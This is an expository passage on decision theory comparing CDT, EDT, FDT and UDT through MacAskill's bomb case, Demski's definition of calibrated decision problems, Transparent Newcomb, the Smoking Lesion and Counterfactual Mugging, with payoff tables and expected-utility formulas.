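MacAskill's example against FDT is a single decision by design. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right, and her note explains this. Under CDT and EDT, the agent pays the $100, but under FDT it takes Left, because an agent whose algorithm outputs "Left" will almost certainly never find a bomb there.

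Before the prediction, the policy of taking Left has a 10<sup>−24</sup> chance of burning the agent to death, and the policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. Once the agent has read the note, though, it knows that taking Left means death. MacAskill holds that when an agent is certain of the outcome of every option, it should take the best one.

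In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski replied that a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. The story of the bomb mentions a predictor who could have done otherwise, so he thinks we may judge a policy by how it does across everything the construction could produce. Another commenter found a version of MacAskill's objection that works for people. A selfish agent that might be a simulation could take Right, reasoning that its choice matters to itself only if it is real. UDT can't represent this preference, because its utility function ranks histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

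A defender of CDT can also ask who chooses the policy. In a 2026 debate under *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong*, a commenter asked why "decide to follow FDT" should count as an available action for an agent that isn't allowed any other way of binding itself. If the option exists early enough to affect a prediction, an agent that follows CDT can choose it too. A one-decision agent has no earlier moment to make that choice, so its designer chooses the policy instead.

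### Demski's definition of a decision problem

Demski developed his reply in *Coherent Care*, posted on LessWrong on 27 February 2026. He describes three stances a decision theorist can take. In the advice stance, the theorist counsels someone who already faces a choice. In the design stance, the theorist builds a decision procedure and sees how well it does in a range of problems. In the naturalist stance, the theorist observes that the world contains agents and tries to understand what they are. Demski says these stances correspond very roughly to Wyeth's three levels. But Wyeth treats the levels as separate fields, all concerned with what is best, whereas Demski treats the stances as perspectives on one field and considers the naturalist stance descriptive.

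From the advice stance, a problem is what Demski calls a decision-point, which consists of a subjective state and a set of available actions. The subjective state contains the agent's probabilities and utilities and, for CDT, causal information. The ordering process faces a decision-point in which state 1 has probability 0.7, the payoffs are those in the shop's table, and the actions are printing A and printing B.

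A decision procedure *δ* assigns an action to every decision-point. Demski then defines a decision problem *D* as a function that takes a whole procedure and returns a utility and a world, possibly with some randomness:

$$\delta:(s,A)\mapsto a\in A,\qquad D:\delta\mapsto(u,w)$$

Here *s* is the subjective state, *A* is the set of available actions, *u* is the utility, and *w* is a record of what happened, including the action. The problem has no access to the procedure's source code, but it can consult the procedure any number of times, with different decision-points as input. For the sealed ordering process, *D* picks a season, consults *δ* once and returns the payoff. For Newcomb's problem, *D* consults *δ* once to fill the boxes and again when the agent chooses, so a problem with one real action can still involve two consultations.

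With this definition, a theorist can check whether a procedure fits a problem by inserting the procedure, calculating what happens, and comparing the result with the beliefs the agent is given in the problem. If they match, Demski calls the problem calibrated for that procedure. He considers it unfair to describe a situation wrongly to an agent and then blame it for choosing badly.

### Two transparent boxes

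In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. With the amounts from the ordinary problem, the small box always contains $1,000, and the large one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An honest and extremely accurate predictor, Omega, fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one behind in a certain situation. In one version Omega considers what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and in another what it would do on seeing it empty. If Omega never errs, the four possible policies earn these amounts:

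| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Omega considers the full case | Omega considers the empty case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | Take the large box only | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Take the large box only | Take both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Take both | Take the large box only | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under both CDT and EDT, the agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, because by then the contents are certain and the small box adds $1,000. It finds the large box empty in both versions and leaves with $1,000. UDT selects the best policy in the column. If Omega considers the full case, the agent should leave the small box when the large one is full. If Omega considers the empty case, the agent should leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full. A commenter pointed out that *Coherent Care* describes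 the full-case version but draws the conclusion that fits the empty-case one. Demski says that the variations matter little on most theories, but they change which policy UDT selects.

Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that defenders of FDT judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. CDT and EDT both fail here by that measure, and Demski's definition lets him count the failure as fair. An agent that follows CDT sees an empty box, while one that follows either version of UDT sees a full box, and both correctly believe what they see.

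One reader of the essay had the opposite intuition, that Transparent Newcomb was the badly defined case. If Omega is perfect and the large box is full, the agent can't take both boxes, so taking both shouldn't be listed as an option. This objection works if the predictor is perfect and the problem starts at the moment of choice. It is weaker if the problem starts before Omega fills the boxes, because the result is then easy to calculate for any decision procedure.

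It also disappears if Omega sometimes errs. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and is right 99% of the time. An agent that leaves the small box only when the large one is full expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or $990,010. An agent that always takes both expects 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000, or $11,000. Either agent may see a full box or an empty one, so every action is possible. The dispute over what to do with a full box remains, because taking both still guarantees an extra $1,000.

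### The Smoking Lesion

The Smoking Lesion has the same structure as the toxoplasmosis problem. A genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Suppose the numbers are the same too, so half the population has the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. The agent smokes under CDT and abstains under EDT, as with petting the kitten.

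If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, with or without the lesion, so only half of smokers have it, not the 80% specified in the problem. If everyone follows EDT and believes the published figures, nobody smokes, and half of non-smokers have the lesion instead of 20%. In both cases, the agents' beliefs, as specified in the problem, are false. Demski concludes that nobody can consistently put CDT into this problem.

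Correcting the agent's beliefs removes the disagreement between EDT and CDT. Among other things, Demski suggests giving the agent a "trembling hand", so that it takes every action with at least a small probability. If the tremble is independent of the lesion, half of those who smoke and half of those who abstain will have the lesion. EDT then uses the same 50% as CDT and also recommends smoking.

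A defender of the example might say that the lesion affects the agent's decision by giving it an urge to smoke. A comment quoted in *Counterfactuals Smoking Lesion vs Newcomb's* replies that a procedure with a disposition to smoke isn't FDT but some other decision theory, and the same applies to CDT and EDT. Also, as with the kitten, an agent that feels the urge has the bad news before it chooses. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

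Some versions of the tickle defence don't require the agent to notice its desire first. In one, the agent becomes confident as it deliberates that it will smoke, and this confidence reveals the desire. *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a post on Schwarz's blog, objects that an agent certain of smoking has already made up its mind, and that EDT then leaves the value of not smoking undefined. The trembling hand avoids this difficulty by keeping the probability of each option above zero.

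The philosopher David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence shows Newcomb problems can't arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover agents that are only partly rational. Demski attributes Lewis's view to the advice stance, since an adviser may have to help people who don't know themselves well, whereas a designer wouldn't deliberately build an agent with that flaw. Demski adds that even an agent with no insight into its own workings should learn over time how it behaves. A one-decision agent can't learn this way, so its designer has to supply any self-knowledge it needs.

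Savage set a precedent for rejecting a decision problem as badly posed. In a seminar talk, Jason Konek discusses an example in which an agent can pay 10 for protection against a possible loss of 400. Protection may make the loss less likely, but comparing the outcomes state by state ignores this and favours not buying, since −400 beats −410 if the loss occurs and 0 beats −10 if it doesn't. Savage held that the problem is ill-posed unless the probabilities of the states are independent of the acts. If a state counts as dependent on an act whenever the act is evidence about it, his rule would also exclude Newcomb's problem, which Demski wants to keep.

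### The case for UDT and its price

For a broad class of problems, Demski's requirement leads to UDT. He assumes that each consultation gives the procedure an observation, and that the procedure has no memory of other consultations and has correct beliefs given the observation. An observation that never occurs is exempt, so Omega may ask about a full box that the agent will never see. If we accept this requirement and judge procedures by their average results, the best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected utility, which UDT selects. Demski therefore rejects the idea that UDT merely answers a different question from CDT and EDT.

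CDT and EDT would do better under a stricter requirement, that the agent's beliefs be correct on every occasion when the problem consults the procedure, including imaginary ones. Omega would have to ask what the agent would do on seeing what *appears* to be a full box, and the agent would need the right probability that the box was real. The agent would then be in the same position as Wyeth's agent that may be in a simulation, and could reach the better result without ignoring what it has seen. But the stricter requirement needs a rule for counting several consultations in one run, which is the same difficulty as setting *α* for the absent-minded driver. Demski prefers the weaker requirement because it seems to allow more kinds of predictor, though he says he could come to see the two as equally expressive.

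He concedes that UDT has a real cost. It needs a prior, meaning the probabilities from before any observation, and the decision problem doesn't give the procedure one. The problem known as Counterfactual Mugging makes this easy to see. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. With *p* as the probability of heads before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

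$$10{,}000\,p-100\,(1-p)$$

which is positive when *p* is above about 0.0099. A fair coin makes the policy worth $4,950. If *p* is 0.005, the policy loses $49.50.

The agent decides after the coin has landed tails, when it is certain that heads didn't occur. Unless its subjective state records the earlier odds, its decision-point is the same for both coins, so no function from decision-points to actions can have it pay for one coin and refuse for the other. UDT therefore defines a best procedure for each problem, but not one procedure that is best for all of them. CDT and EDT need only the decision-point, although for CDT it must include the causal information that CDT uses.

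The drawback is minor if the agent already has a prior, as AIXI does. It is more serious for a real agent, since it is unclear what a real agent's prior is or which mathematical truths it should include, and more serious still if the agent later adopts concepts that its prior couldn't express. Demski suggests storing the prior in the subjective state alongside the current beliefs. He also admits that calibration is unrealistic, because agents can be deeply mistaken and Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee recovery. He would give up calibration only for a theory of when an agent can learn what situation it is in.

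### One purpose across many decisions

Demski also argues from the naturalist stance. The parts of an animal serve common purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks an agent is likewise a collection of related decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict.

In the chain of eleven shops, for example, each process prints A even if all of them care only about the chain's total profit, because its own slip can't change what the supplier finds in the code. Advice that looks correct at each decision-point therefore leads to a worse result, by every process's own preferences, than if they all printed B. Demski suggests treating a result as a sign of conflict if another procedure would be better from some decision-points and worse from none.

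The same concern motivates his research on agents that keep their properties over time. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties under several versions of UDT. Löb's theorem had posed serious obstacles to earlier work on agents that reason by proof.

Shared purpose doesn't always require ignoring what one has observed. Demski allows that an agent may refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging because it wants utility in the real world, not in the world where the coin landed the other way. He treats such an agent as unsure what it should care about, with the coin settling part of that uncertainty. This part of the theory, which he describes as unfinished, weakens his case against separate answers for acts and policies, because an agent could have preferences that make the act-by-act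 answer correct.

### What each side must show

Demski's definition also gives a precise condition for treating the single decision separately. Suppose a problem consults the procedure exactly once in each run, and depends on it only through its answer. If *o* is the observation, the expected utility is

$$\mathbb{E}[u]=\sum_o P(o)\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\mid o,\delta(o)\big]$$

Nothing consults the procedure before the observation, so *P*(*o*) is the same for every procedure. Each term of the expected utility therefore depends only on what the procedure does with one observation, and choosing the best action for each observation separately gives the best policy. If the agent's beliefs are also correct and give every action some probability, CDT, EDT and UDT all recommend the same actions.

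Transparent Newcomb violates the condition because the probability of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do if it saw one. Whether an agent acts once matters less than how many events in its world depend on its decision procedure.

To establish that the one-decision agent is a separate problem, Wyeth's side would have to show that important decisions meet this condition, or come close enough that extra consultations don't change the best action. How close is enough depends on the stakes, since a predictor barely better than chance makes EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem but not in the shop's. Wyeth expects logical connections between complex systems to fade quickly, which would help his case if true, but he offers this as a judgement, without measurements.

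Demski's side would have to show that extra consultations are common outside thought experiments and strong enough to change what an agent should do. It would also have to explain where the prior comes from. The argument from shared purpose has little force against an agent that is consulted only once, since its decision has no other decision to conflict with. Schwarz discusses the principle that if it is rational to choose a plan, it should be rational to carry it out. Some forms of CDT violate this principle when there are several choice points, but with a single choice point and nobody predicting the choice, the plan and the act are the same thing.

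UDT depends on a single decision, because the agent selects a policy once, before any observation, and everything it does later follows from that selection. Demski objects to treating a decision-point as a complete problem, but he doesn't deny that isolated decisions are a proper subject for theory. A critic who did deny it would also have to reject UDT's policy selection.

Both sides assume that the agent's beliefs are right when it decides. Demski's calibration requirement makes this assumption explicit, and action theory relies on it whenever a theorist writes probabilities such as 0.7 and 0.3 above the columns of a table. A one-decision agent can't correct these probabilities later, so someone must show that its input is good enough to produce them.
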